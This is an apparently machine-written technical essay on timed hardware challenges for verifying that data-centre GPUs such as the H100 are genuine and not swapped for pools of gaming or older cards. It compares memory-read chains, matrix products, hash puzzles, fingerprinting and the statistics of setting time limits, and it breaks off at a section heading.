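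Faster algorithms weaken the bound slightly. *Strong Scaling of Matrix Multiplication Algorithms and Memory-Independent Communication Lower Bounds* (2012) shows that with Strassen's method, the minimum data each chip must exchange falls as 1/k^0.71 instead of 1/k^0.67. The bound assumes that every pair of chips has its own link, but gaming cards in one computer share the host's memory, so a real pool is likely to be slower than the bound implies.

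### A dataset too big for one card

Suppose the challenge reads from 60 gigabytes of random data. An H100 can hold all of it, while three RTX 5090s with 32 gigabytes each have to store 20 gigabytes apiece. If each read determines the address of the next and the addresses are random, about two thirds of the reads go to a different card from the previous read.

The H100 and RTX 5090 take about the same time to read from their own memory. Manjunath and Ramachandra M (2026), in *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100*, measured about 353 nanoseconds on an H100. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* gives 329 nanoseconds for the RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090.

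Reading from another card takes longer, by an amount that depends on the link. The B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined by a very short link that carries 10 terabytes per second. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a read takes 295 nanoseconds from the near half's memory and 489 from the far half's. A read between separate cards is unlikely to be faster than the far-half read. *Harvest* (2026) confirms that NVLink has a shorter delay than PCIe, and *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019) found that in older servers the delay also depended on which two GPUs were communicating.

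For a single chain of reads, the average delay per step is one third of the local delay plus two thirds of the remote delay. If a remote read took only 489 nanoseconds, the average would be 436 nanoseconds and r would be 1.23. If it took one microsecond, r would be 2.2, and if it took 10 microseconds, as a transfer through the host does, r would be 19. A verifier could measure the actual delay of a given link with the method in *GPU Graph Processing on CXL-Based Microsecond-Latency External Memory* (2023). The test fills 16 gigabytes with 134 million pointers, each giving the location of the next, and times a small group of GPU threads as they follow them.

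A desktop computer would still pass a challenge that used a single chain, since *PoSME* puts a random read from desktop memory at only 40 to 50 nanoseconds. To exclude desktops, the challenge has to use the accelerator's bandwidth by running many chains at once.

#### Many chains at once

Bandwidth equals data in flight divided by the delay, a relation known as Little's law. An H100 that reads 3,350 gigabytes per second with a delay of 353 nanoseconds has about 1.2 megabytes in flight. If each read fetches 128 bytes, keeping that much data in flight takes about 9,200 chains.

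With many more chains than that, a pool can hide even a long read delay, because each card advances other chains while one waits for data from another card. Bandwidth still limits the pool's speed. A PCIe link with a delay of one microsecond is full once about 400 reads are in flight, and any further reads have to queue.

Suppose the chains read 60 gigabytes in total. The H100 needs 0.018 seconds. In the pool, 40 gigabytes have to cross between cards, so each card receives 13.3 gigabytes over its link.

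| Link | Speed in one direction (GB/s) | Time for 13.3 GB (seconds) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 3.0 | 12.5 | 1.07 | 60 |
| PCIe 4.0 | 25 | 0.53 | 30 |
| PCIe 5.0 | about 50 | 0.27 | 15 |
| NVLink, V100 | 150 | 0.089 | 5.0 |
| NVLink, H100 | 450 | 0.030 | 1.7 |

The RTX 5090s have r = 15, and even 32-gigabyte V100s joined by NVLink have r = 5. These figures assume the H100 reads at its full rated speed, which requires a well-tuned program. Manjunath and Ramachandra M found that bandwidth peaked at about 3,050 gigabytes per second when each thread issued two reads at a time, and was 35% lower with eight reads. A badly tuned challenge would cut the RTX 5090s' r from 15 to about 9.

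### Large models on old cards

Hobbyists regularly run large language models on pools of cheap cards with slow links, which might seem to contradict these figures. *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a former cryptocurrency-mining machine with 72 gigabytes of memory across mismatched cards. The machine ran a 120-billion-parameter model over a PCIe link one sixteenth of the usual width, and the link was only 10% busy.

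HardverFokusz.hu's *Olcsó AI-szerverek építhetők bányász riserrel* (2026) covers another test by the same person, with a single 8-gigabyte card. The card generated 56 tokens (word fragments) per second both in a full-width slot and over the narrow link. Only loading the model was slower over the narrow link, with an eight-second delay.

A language model works well over slow links because its layers run in a fixed order. Each card can store some of the layers, and for each token it passes only a few thousand numbers to the next card. The weights, which make up nearly all of the data, stay on the cards that store them.

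But when a pool splits a model this way, its cards work on a request one at a time, so a single request gets the memory of all the cards but the speed of only one. The speeds add up only when the pool handles several requests at once, with each card working on a different one. These reports therefore show that large amounts of pooled memory are cheap, but not that old cards can match an H100's speed.

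The same reasoning applies to a challenge that reads 60 gigabytes in a fixed order. Three RTX 5090s that take turns need 0.034 seconds for one pass, so r is 1.9. If the challenge has many independent passes, all three cards can work at once and r falls to about 0.6. With random reads over the same three cards, r was 15.

### What makes a challenge hard to pool

The test should therefore read memory in an unpredictable order, with each address depending on earlier results. The data should also fill most of the genuine chip's memory, so that cards with less memory have to split it between them.

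If a simple formula generates each block of data from a seed, a card can recalculate a missing block instead of fetching it. *PoSME* prevents this by having the program overwrite a block after each series of reads with a value that depends on what it has just read. Once the program has overwritten each block four times on average, a machine that stores none of the data has to do about ten times as much work.

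Changing the data also defeats pools in which each card holds a complete copy. An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory and costs $8,500, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Workstation GPU Review*. On its own, it has r = 1.9 for bandwidth. But if the data never changes, two of these cards can each store all 60 gigabytes and take half of the chains, which brings r down to 0.94 with no exchange at all. If the chains keep changing data that they all share, each card has to send its changes to the other. (The challenge then has to fix the order of the changes, or genuine chips could give different answers.)

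Finally, each chain should carry about as much information from step to step as it reads at each step. Otherwise a pool can save bandwidth by sending the chain's running result to the card that holds the next block, instead of fetching the block. If the result is 32 bytes long and the block is 128, this cuts the traffic to a quarter, and the r of 15 for the RTX 5090s drops to 3.7. It also speeds up a single chain, because the message has to travel only one way.

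Among arithmetic tests, a long chain of small matrix products in which both inputs to each product are earlier results protects best against pooled weaker chips. Multiplying matrices generated from a seed offers almost no protection, however large the matrices are.

### What a pool costs

Old data-centre cards are cheap. One hobbyist added a V100 to a gaming computer for $266 (Tyson, 2026, *AI enthusiast adds Nvidia Tesla V100 as loud as a lawnmower*). A machine with three V100s cost $1,042, or about $350 per card (Downing, 2026, *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second*), and one with four 32-gigabyte V100s cost $3,500, or $875 per card (Downing, 2026, *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s*). The cheapest pool is probably a $35 crypto mining rig with 54 gigabytes of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Reddit user pays $35 for a crypto mining rig*), but its cards date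 from around 2017 and are much too slow to replace an H100.

Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 125 TFLOPS for 16-bit matrix products, so seven of them have r = 1.13 and narrowly meet a limit of 1.15. The table compares the pools that could meet this limit at data-sheet speeds. The V100 prices include the rest of the machine, while the other prices cover only the cards. The RTX 5090 is listed at its launch price of $1,999.

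| Challenge | Smallest pool | Price | Power under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded matrix product | 7 V100s | $2,400–6,100 | 2,100 W |
| Seeded matrix product | 5 RTX 5090s | $10,000 | 2,900 W |
| Random reads, fixed data | 2 RTX PRO 6000s | $17,000 | 1,200 W |
| Random reads, changing data | 58 RTX 5090s | $116,000 | 33,000 W |

The last row assumes that all 58 cards can use their full link speed at the same time, which no single computer allows, so the true cost would be higher. It also leaves out the possibility of moving chains to the data, which would make the pool smaller if the verifier didn't prevent it.

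By comparison, a year's rent for an H100 is about $13,600 at the lower of SemiAnalysis's two rates. If the challenge is a seeded matrix product, a smuggler who has to leave a pool behind for each missing H100 could therefore recover the pool's cost within a year. Electricity adds little to that cost because the five RTX 5090s, which together draw four times as much power as an H100, need it for only about 20 seconds per test.

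Large pools are harder to hide. If the verifier challenges every registered chip at a site at once, a cheater would need 5,000 RTX 5090s to replace 1,000 missing H100s. Those cards would cost $10 million and draw 2.9 megawatts during the test. An inspector would notice that many gaming cards, but could easily miss the seven V100s needed to replace a single H100.

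## Choosing what the challenge should exercise

In the best challenge, genuine chips all finish in nearly the same time and substitutes take much longer. Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of task: hash puzzles, long chains of squarings, matrix multiplication, and a check that 60 gigabytes of data are in the chip's own memory. They ran the first two on a T4, an older and cheaper data-centre card, and the other two on an H100.

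The researchers wanted to find out whether a chip was busy with something else, so they ran each task on only one model of GPU and did not calculate error rates. Their timings show how steady each task's running time is on a single chip, but the impostor ratios have to come from other measurements.

### Puzzles that depend on luck

In a hash puzzle, the chip tries one input after another until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. Each try succeeds with the same small probability p, so a chip that makes R tries per second needs 1/(R × p) seconds on average. The actual time varies enormously. The chance that the search lasts longer than t seconds is

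e^(−R × p × t),

which is an exponential distribution. A chip that has already searched for ten seconds is no closer to a solution than when it started. The 1,000 solving times that Monfared and colleagues recorded on the T4 followed this pattern.

A single puzzle is therefore nearly useless for identifying hardware. For a genuine chip to pass 99% of the time, the time limit has to be 4.6 times its average solving time, which is 6.6 times its median. A chip a fifth as fast would meet that limit 60% of the time. These figures assume that all genuine chips are equally fast. Real chips vary in speed, which would make the problem slightly worse.

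Adding up the times of many puzzles helps, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Monfared and colleagues suggest using at least 20 and give a limit for the total time of n puzzles:

limit = χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2λ).

Here λ is the slowest acceptable number of solutions per second and α is the false rejection rate. χ²(2n, 1 − α) is the value that a chi-squared variable with 2n degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − α. With 20 puzzles and α = 1%, the limit is 1.59 times the expected total time, and a chip half as fast would still pass 18% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1.15 times the expected total time would take about 260 puzzles and leave no room for differences between chips.

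Such puzzles are attractive because they are easy to check. The chip may need millions of tries to find a solution, but the verifier can confirm it with one hash. Freivalds' algorithm already checks a matrix product with little computation, so a matrix multiplication challenge can be easy to check without depending on luck.

Ordinary hash functions also run faster on the wrong hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that Specops, a password-security company, compared benchmark results for five of them. The RTX 5090 gaming card was 11% to 94% faster than the H200 across the five, so its impostor ratio r would be between 0.52 and 0.90.

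The comparison did not include Argon2id, the memory-intensive hash that Monfared and colleagues use. Its speed should depend mainly on memory bandwidth, which would give the RTX 5090 a ratio of about 1.87 against an H100. But two cards can split the guesses, which would lower the ratio to 0.94.

### Chains of squarings

Repeated squaring involves no luck. The verifier supplies a starting number g and a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The chip squares g, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and repeats this with each new remainder for a total of T steps. The result is g^(2^T) modulo N. Each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without the two primes.

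The verifier can check the result without repeating the chain. Hashing the inputs and the result gives a prime q, and the operator divides 2^T by q to get a quotient k and a remainder m. The operator then sends g^k modulo N as a proof. Since 2^T = k × q + m, the verifier raises the proof to the power q, multiplies it by g^m, and checks whether the product equals the claimed result. Both exponents are short, so the check is fast even when T is in the millions.

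On the T4, a batch of these chains took an average of 5.216 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds, or 0.35%. A limit 1% above the average would be almost three standard deviations away. But this standard deviation covers only repeated runs on one chip, and chips with different clock speeds would still differ by the usual few percent.

Steady timing helps little here because weaker hardware is just as fast. A single chain uses a tiny part of the chip, so its speed depends on the clock and on how many clock cycles a squaring takes. NMRbox, a computing service for scientists, lists a maximum clock of 1,755 MHz for its H100 PCIe. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) reports that an RTX 5090 ran at 2,857 MHz during an hour of full load. If a squaring takes the same number of cycles on both cards, the gaming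 card has r = 0.61. A desktop processor has an even higher clock.

Running thousands of chains at once fills the whole chip but doesn't solve the problem, because the squarings run on the GPU's ordinary cores, where the RTX 5090 is also faster than the H100. Independent chains are easy to share among several cards, too.

A higher clock speed doesn't help with every sequential task. Alpay and Başaran measured how long each chip takes to read from its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. Reads took 120 to 174 nanoseconds on the RTX 5090 and 89 to 136 on the L40. If the L40 were the genuine chip, a chain of such reads would take the RTX 5090 about 1.3 times as long, though a desktop processor would still pass easily.

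### Matrix products

Large matrix products use the tensor cores, so the A100, the RTX 5090 and the H20 compute them much more slowly than the H100. They can't distinguish chips with the same tensor-core speed. The Kempner Institute's *Which Kempner Partition Should Your Job Run On?*, a guide for users of a Harvard cluster, reports that the H100 and H200 multiplied matrices equally fast, within the variation between runs.

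Monfared and colleagues' matrix test also depends on luck. The chip multiplies pairs of matrices, each with 32,768 rows, until the hash of a product falls below a target, so its finishing times have the same exponential spread as in the hash puzzle. The paper reports two different average times for an idle H100 in what appears to be the same setting, 1.321 and 2.258 seconds. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because even an average over 100 trials would be uncertain by only about 10%. The ratio between two times from the same experiment is therefore more reliable than either time alone.

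The verifier can avoid the problem by asking for a fixed number of products. The remaining variation would come from the chips and their conditions, giving a slow-tail factor of about 1.05 to 1.15.

Chutes, a commercial platform that runs AI models on GPUs owned by anonymous operators, already uses a timed test to catch operators who claim a better GPU than they have. According to the company, the test times the GPU on a series of matrix multiplications and returns only slices of the matrices, to save data transfer. The company publishes neither the code nor any error rates.

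Chutes uses an older matrix library and OpenCL, a programming system that works on many makes of GPU. This combination probably doesn't use Nvidia's tensor cores. If so, an RTX 5090 gaming card would score higher than an H100 on the speed part of the test, and only the memory part would show that it was a substitute. A verifier who needs to identify one model should give up compatibility with other makes and write the challenge for that model's fastest circuits.

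#### How small the matrices should be

A chain of small matrix products, each using two earlier results, is the hardest version for pools of gaming cards. But matrices with 4,096 rows may be too large for the test to exclude old data-centre cards with fast links. Eight V100s joined by NVLink at 150 gigabytes per second need at least 0.084 milliseconds to exchange the data for one product, while the H100 needs 0.14 milliseconds to calculate it. The V100s could therefore exchange data while they calculate, and their combined arithmetic rate is slightly higher than the H100's.

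With 2,048 rows, the exchange between the V100s takes 0.021 milliseconds, and the H100 needs 0.017. The V100s therefore take at least 1.2 times as long as the H100, before counting the time they spend waiting for one another at every step. Finding the best size requires timing real hardware, because the H100 is also less efficient on small matrix products.

### Data that has to be in the chip's memory

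Monfared and colleagues ran their memory test with 60 gigabytes of random data, which the chip had to read in scattered pieces. They compared response times when the data was in the H100's own memory and when it was in the host computer's memory. In 550 measurements, the gap was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network. The two cases also stayed clearly distinct when the chip accessed the data in advance and when the challenge came from a remote machine.

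The gap would be about three times as large if the challenge had to read all 60 gigabytes. D-Robotics' *GPU Test Report* (2026) gives a speed of 55.5 gigabytes per second for the link between host and GPU on one H100 server. At that speed, the link can move about 19 gigabytes in 350 milliseconds.

This experiment compares an H100 with itself, and its slow case corresponds to a card that can hold none of the data. A 32-gigabyte card would show about half the gap. If a card can hold all the data, the verifier has to rely on differences in bandwidth.

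Even if a substitute's memory is overclocked by 10%, the genuine H100 has 1.53 times the bandwidth of the H100 PCIe and 1.49 times that of the A100. If the genuine H100 reads at the best measured rate of 3,050 gigabytes per second instead of its rated 3,350, the ratios fall to 1.39 and 1.36. The margin is still comfortable, because genuine chips under one operator differ by only about 1% on such tasks. A bandwidth test is therefore useful against the H100 PCIe, which the matrix test can't reliably exclude, but it can't exclude the H20, the H200 or the Ascend 950DT.

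### What other work does to the timing

A genuine chip that is running something else can be as slow as an impostor. When Monfared and colleagues ran their matrix puzzle on an H100 alongside various language models, the average time rose from 2.258 seconds to between 2.995 and 4.685 seconds, with larger models causing longer delays. That is a slowdown of 1.33 to 2.07 times, compared with ratios of 1.31 for an H100 PCIe and 2.0 for a typical Ascend 950DT.

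A time limit long enough for the busiest of these H100s to meet would let both of those substitutes pass. It might not catch even the A100, because that chip's ratio is only 2.1 after the allowances. An operator with a substitute could also blame every late answer on other work.

Other tasks are sensitive to different kinds of work. The squarings slow down when another program uses the ordinary cores, and the matrix puzzle slows down when one uses the tensor cores. The memory test can be late when another program needs the same memory. When that program was Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large for the H100's memory, part of the 60 gigabytes spilled into host memory and the answers came late.

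Monfared and colleagues consider this sensitivity to other work useful, but a verifier who wants to identify the chip's model should reserve the chip for the test.

#### What a reservation costs

A 20-second test on an H100 costs about one cent at a rental price of $1.78 an hour. If stopping the other work, restarting the machine and resuming takes ten minutes, the cost rises to 30 cents per chip, or about $3,000 for a cluster of 10,000. One interruption like this each month would take up about 0.02% of the chip's time.

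Large training runs could lose more, because all their chips work in step and an interrupted run has to resume from its last saved copy. Testing all the chips at once at least limits this to one interruption.

Without the restart, the challenge could interrupt work for much less time and give the operator much less advance notice. A matrix with 4,096 rows takes up only 34 megabytes, so a paused program can leave its data in the GPU's memory during a matrix challenge. The read test needs the space that data occupies, but at the speeds D-Robotics measured, moving 60 gigabytes to host memory and back takes about two seconds. Skipping the restart requires software that can pause the program cleanly and a host with enough free memory. The verifier could then ask for a restart only when an answer is late.

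A verifier could run a timed challenge on GPU servers before they join a cluster's normal work, when their chips are not yet in use. AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes a tool that checks servers at that point, and the challenge could be added to that check. But the operator decides when the check happens, so it can't replace tests at unexpected times.

Reserving memory all the time would leave far less of it for other work. Monfared and colleagues keep 60 gigabytes of data in place between challenges, which takes up three quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100. In their ten-minute trials, this used hardly any extra power and barely slowed the language models that still fitted, unlike the other three tests, which ran continuously. They keep the data there to catch hidden use of the memory between tests. A verifier who only wants to identify the chip needs the data there only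 during the test, and can have the operator load it after the reservation begins.

### Reading the pattern of memory delays

None of these tasks can exclude a faster chip. Alpay and Alpay measure memory delays rather than total speed. Each of the chip's processing units takes a turn reading from 64 places spread across the memory, bypassing the cache and finishing each read before starting the next. The result is a table of delays with a row for each unit and a column for each place.

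A program then looks for the best way to divide the units into two groups. On the H200, the delays of the two groups had a correlation of −0.95, so places close to one group were far from the other. The correlation was −0.76 on the B200 and zero on the undivided V100. The extra delay for crossing between the halves of a B200 is more than 300 times the typical variation that Alpay and Alpay measured on an RTX 5090. One complete set of measurements takes about 2.5 seconds.

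This could separate a faster chip from a slower one because the answer has to match a pattern, not just arrive in time, and a B200 that has been slowed down still doesn't have the layout of an H200.

#### Too few chips

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs, one of each model, so their results don't show how much the layout varies between GPUs of the same model. Closely related models may also look the same. Alpay and Başaran cite earlier work that found a two-part division in both the A100 and the H100, though the two models differ in the number of units. The H200 is an H100 with different memory, so it probably has the same layout and arithmetic speed.

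Finer details of the pattern can't define a chip model, because they differ between chips of the same model. Alpay and Başaran measured average cache delays of 277.5 and 277.8 cycles on two L40s, but the cards' detailed patterns had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the two apart every time.

The details also change when the chip is busy. A program trained to recognise an L40's processing units while the card was idle got only 8.5% right under load, but 91.4% after training under load. A verifier who uses these details therefore has to control the test conditions as carefully as for a speed test.

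#### Timings that the operator reports

A more serious problem is that the delays are too short to time over a network, so the verifier has to rely on the timings the operator reports.

Alpay and Alpay combine hashes of the program, its settings and the results into a certificate. This stops anyone from changing the results later, but it doesn't show that they were true. An operator who had once measured a genuine H200 could submit those results from any machine. Adding a fresh random number to the certificate would prove only that the certificate was new, because the operator could still put the old results in it.

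*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* offers a partial answer by making the expected result depend on the verifier's random number. The processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the function records the value each one gets. Small physical differences between chips affect the order in which the units reach the counter. The random number determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits first.

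The verifier records each chip's results for many secret random numbers before the chip is sold, and later uses each number only once so that old answers are useless. In the trial with 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs identified it every time.

Someone might still predict the outcome of the race. Simulating a GPU cycle by cycle is normally much slower than running it, but the verifier has to accept slightly noisy answers, so a rough model might be good enough. A faster chip would also have more time to run such a model. The paper leaves open whether this would work, and whether the results stay stable after transport and across temperatures. The method also identifies individual chips, so it only works for chips the verifier has measured.

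### Where a margin exists

The grid below assumes the genuine chip is a reserved H100 SXM. "Yes" means a time limit could pass healthy H100s and exclude the substitute, given the earlier allowances for better software and overclocking. For the two pattern tests, "yes" means the verifier could tell the chips apart.

| Challenge | How closely genuine chips agree | Faster chip, such as a B200 | Single slower chip | Pool of slower chips |
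|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hash puzzles | Poorly; the limit has to be about 1.6 times the average | No | No; the RTX 5090 is faster on common hashes | No |
| Chain of squarings | Within a few percent | No | No; the RTX 5090 has a higher clock | No; one card is enough |
| Large matrix products from a seed | Slow-tail factor of 1.05–1.15 | No | Yes for the A100, RTX 5090 and H20; doubtful for the Ascend 950DT; no for the H100 PCIe | No |
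| Chain of small matrix products | Probably the same | No | Probably the same | Yes for gaming cards; doubtful for V100s with NVLink |
| Scattered reads of 60 GB of changing data | Within about 1% | No | Yes for the RTX 5090, A100 and H100 PCIe; no for the H20 and Ascend 950DT | Yes for cards that can't each hold all the data |
| Pattern of memory delays | Unknown; one chip per model tested | Only if the operator reports honestly | Only if the operator reports honestly | Only if the operator reports honestly |
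| Race with a secret random number | Each chip has its own expected answer | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The verifier should use both the chain of small matrix products and the scattered reads, because each excludes chips that the other lets through. The H20 passes the reads but is far too slow at matrix products, while the H100 PCIe might pass the matrix test but lacks the bandwidth for the reads. Both tests should run during the same reservation, each with its own time limit, because a limit on the combined time would let a chip offset a slow result on one test with a fast result on the other. An operator could still send each test to a different card, but would then need two accelerators to replace one.

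## Setting one time limit for a whole chip model

The matrix test and the read test each need a time limit that nearly every healthy chip can meet. The simplest scheme gives all chips of a model the same limit, so the verifier needs no records of individual chips. The methods researchers used to set limits for earlier timed tests are a good place to start.

### How earlier tests chose their limits

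Three earlier tests look for altered software by having a program compute a checksum of its own code. An attacker who has changed the program can still get the right checksum by reading from a clean copy of the code, but this takes extra instructions on every pass through a loop. After enough passes, the delay becomes noticeable.

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer* (2005), calculated how many passes that takes. Let a be the most time an attacker could gain by other means, o the extra clock cycles that cheating costs per pass, and c the processor's clock rate. The attacker is always late if the number of passes, n, satisfies

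n > c × a / o.

On Seshadri and colleagues' local network, a round trip took at most 0.25 milliseconds. An attacker could save another 0.0016 milliseconds by loading the code into the processor's cache beforehand. The attack with the least overhead added 0.6 cycles per pass on a 2.8 GHz processor, so n had to be at least 1.17 million. The researchers used 2.5 million to leave room for variation in the network. Their limit was the expected running time, about 49 milliseconds, plus 0.25 milliseconds for the network.

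Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (2012), tried a similar test on the office network of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They timed 31 identical desktop computers across ten network links, measuring each about 200 times, and set each computer's limits three standard deviations above and below its own average. An early version of the program paused the computer's other processor cores through standard Windows functions, which made the response time vary by up to 16 milliseconds. They removed this step because the variation was far larger than the delay added by the attack they wanted to detect.

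*SAGE* applies the idea to an Nvidia A100. The verifier runs in a protected area of the host computer's processor, so there is no network delay. In 100 runs, the checksum took an average of 0.4941 seconds, and the limit is 2.5 standard deviations above that. *SAGE* imitated an attack by adding one do-nothing instruction to a loop of 428 instructions, which raised the average to 0.4977 seconds.

| Test | Slowdown to detect | Noise | Limit above the expected time | Errors |
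|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | 0.54 ms (1.1%) | network delay of up to 0.25 ms | 0.25 ms (0.5%) | no missed attacks in about 120; 5 false alarms in 60 tests at one of two locations |
| Kovah and colleagues | about 1.9 ms (1.7%) | standard deviation usually near 0.09 ms, at worst 0.44 ms | usually about 0.26 ms (0.2%) | never more than two readings in a row outside the limits on clean computers |
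| *SAGE* | 3.6 ms (0.7%) | standard deviation of 0.9 ms | 2.3 ms (0.5%) | about 0.5% false alarms, calculated from a normal curve |

The five false alarms in 60 tests amount to a rate of 8%, which would be far too high for a large cluster. Seshadri and colleagues attribute them to a poor estimate of the network delay. The 0.5% for *SAGE* is a prediction, and 100 runs are too few to check it.

*SAGE* also shows how much the limit depends on the quality of the program. Its checksum, written in the GPU's native machine code, ran about 230% faster than the version Nvidia's own tools produced. A limit based on the slower version would have given an attacker who used the faster one more than half the allowed time to spare.

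### Why those limits are too tight for this test

All three tests assume that the verifier knows exactly what hardware is answering. Seshadri and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has installed a faster processor and that the machine gets no help from another machine. Both assumptions are in doubt when the hardware may have been substituted.

Kovah and colleagues tested what happens when a machine gets help with the challenge. When a desktop passed the challenge to another equally fast one, the answer took about 1.5 milliseconds longer, which the verifier could detect. But a laptop that normally took 128 milliseconds answered in 111 when it passed the challenge to a desktop, because the desktop's speed more than made up for the time spent passing it along.

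Their 31 computers were also unusually alike, with average times within 0.1% of one another, so limits set from one computer worked fairly well for the rest. AI accelerators under full load differ far more. If chips had the 8% spread that Sinha and colleagues measured on the Summit supercomputer, a limit 0.5% above the median would reject more than a third of them.

A test for substitutes therefore needs a much looser limit. It can often still detect them, because a weaker chip may take tens of percent longer, while altered software adds only about 1%.

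### From a spread to a limit

The 8% spread can be turned into a time limit if the running times of healthy chips follow a normal curve. The spread is four times as wide as the range containing the middle half of the chips. On a normal curve, the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the full spread is 4 × 1.35 = 5.4 standard deviations. One standard deviation is then 8%/5.4, or about 1.5% of the median time.

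Each chip's time also varies a little from run to run. Independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The A100 in *SAGE* had a standard deviation of 0.18% between runs, and adding this to 1.48% gives

√(1.48² + 0.18²) = 1.49%.

The difference between chips therefore matters far more than the noise in each measurement. For a limit z standard deviations above the median, the normal curve gives the share of chips that would miss it:

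| Share of genuine chips rejected | z | Limit above the median | False rejections per 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 4.6% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 5.5% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 6.3% | 1 |

At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, a verifier who tests 100,000 chips every day would get about 100 false rejections a day. Golden and colleagues mention a fleet of 286,212 H100s, which would produce about 286 a day. To get only one a day from 100,000 chips, the verifier has to raise the limit from 4.6% to 6.3%.

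On paper, that is a good bargain, since 1.7 percentage points of extra time remove 99% of the false alarms. (Slow chips tend to stay slow, so the 100 rejections would mostly involve the same chips each day.)

The result depends on the spread, which changes with test conditions. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the power limit on 12 V100s from 300 to 150 watts, the spread doubled from 9% to 18%. With an 18% spread, a time limit that rejects only 0.1% of chips must be 10.3% above the median. This is another reason to restore the maker's power limit before the test.

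The spread also differs between chip models. The slowest of the 128 L40s that Wawdhane and colleagues tested took about 1.15 times as long as the average card. It would have missed every limit in the table, so the verifier has to measure each chip model separately.

### Where the normal curve fails

The normal curve may describe healthy chips reasonably well, but it badly underestimates the number of very slow ones. In the matrix test by Sinha and colleagues, some chips took up to 1.5 times as long as the median. With a standard deviation of 1.5%, a chip that slow is about 34 standard deviations above the median. If times followed a normal curve, such a chip would practically never occur, even in a fleet of billions.

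The 8% figure leaves such outliers out, so a limit calculated from it ignores them as well.

Suppose one chip in 1,000 has a fault that makes it take 30% longer. In a fleet of 100,000, a limit of 6.3% would reject one healthy chip and all 100 faulty ones. Raising the limit to 10% or 20% would make almost no difference, because the faulty chips would still exceed it. The real false rejection rate therefore depends on the number of outliers rather than the shape of the curve.

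The available data give only a rough idea of how common outliers are. In the oil-cooled cluster of 360 GPUs, two ran more than a second slower than the median, a rate of about 0.6%. With only two cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.07% to 2%. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that range would mean 70 to 2,000 outliers.

Readings from the desktop computers at MITRE also fell outside their limits more often than a normal curve would predict, which is 0.27% of the time for limits three standard deviations from the average. When Kovah and colleagues judged computers by one another's limits, about 1.3% of the readings they list fell outside, and in the worst cases 9 out of 190 did. Small differences between the computers probably explain part of the excess.

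Running times are often lopsided too, because many things can delay a task and few can speed it up. Golden and colleagues recorded how long each step took in a training run on more than 64,000 GPUs. The median step took 19.3 seconds, the fastest 5% were at least 1.7 seconds shorter, and the slowest 5% were at least 2.3 seconds longer. These times are for a whole cluster, but those of single chips may well be similarly lopsided.

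#### How many chips a verifier has to test

The verifier can avoid assuming a normal curve by testing many chips and counting how many miss the limit, but ruling out rare misses takes a very large sample.

If a share p of all chips is too slow, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

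(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a verifier tests 100 reference chips and all of them meet the limit, up to 3% of the model's chips could still miss it. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 are too slow, the verifier would need to test about 300,000 chips with no failures. The fleet of 286,212 H100s would fall just short. If one chip in a sample of n fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the verifier would need about 470,000 chips.

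The same rule applies to missed attacks. Seshadri and colleagues missed no attacks in about 120 trials, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%.

Testing the same chips again doesn't help here, because a hundred passes by one fast chip still count as only one chip in the sample. The sample also has to be random. Chips in one building share a cooling system and often come from the same delivery, so 3,000 chips from one site are weaker evidence than 3,000 from thirty sites.

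A more realistic aim is a false rejection rate of one in 1,000. The verifier can test 3,000 randomly chosen chips and set the limit at the slowest chip's time. By the same calculation, there is a 95% chance that no more than one chip in 1,000 will exceed the limit, whatever the distribution of times.

But if the slowest of the 3,000 has a broken cooler and takes 1.5 times as long as the median, the limit ends up 50% above the median. The verifier therefore has to decide which slow chips the test should pass. It seems reasonable to leave out chips with a fault the operator can repair when setting the limit, as long as the verifier accepts that similar chips will fail the test.

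Regular health checks like those of Ujeniya and colleagues find slow chips. If operators repaired these chips, fewer genuine chips would miss the verifier's limit.

### Network delay and the length of the task

The verifier's clock also measures the time messages spend on the network. A 1-millisecond variation in network delay is 1.4% of the 71 milliseconds an H100 needs to multiply two matrices with 32,768 rows, which is almost as large as the standard deviation between chips. For a task that takes 2 seconds, it is only 0.05%.

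The variation can be larger than that, even inside a data centre. Golden and colleagues found that exchanges between servers fluctuated by milliseconds, and the slowest took up to ten times as long as the average. Those exchanges involved many GPUs, so the timing of a short message to a single machine should vary less.

Response time also depends on the network route. Kovah and colleagues moved two computers to five places on their network, from a direct cable to ten links away. Crossing one router made very little difference, but response time rose noticeably once messages crossed three. A verifier with chips at several sites therefore needs a separate network allowance for each site.

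#### Measuring the delay safely

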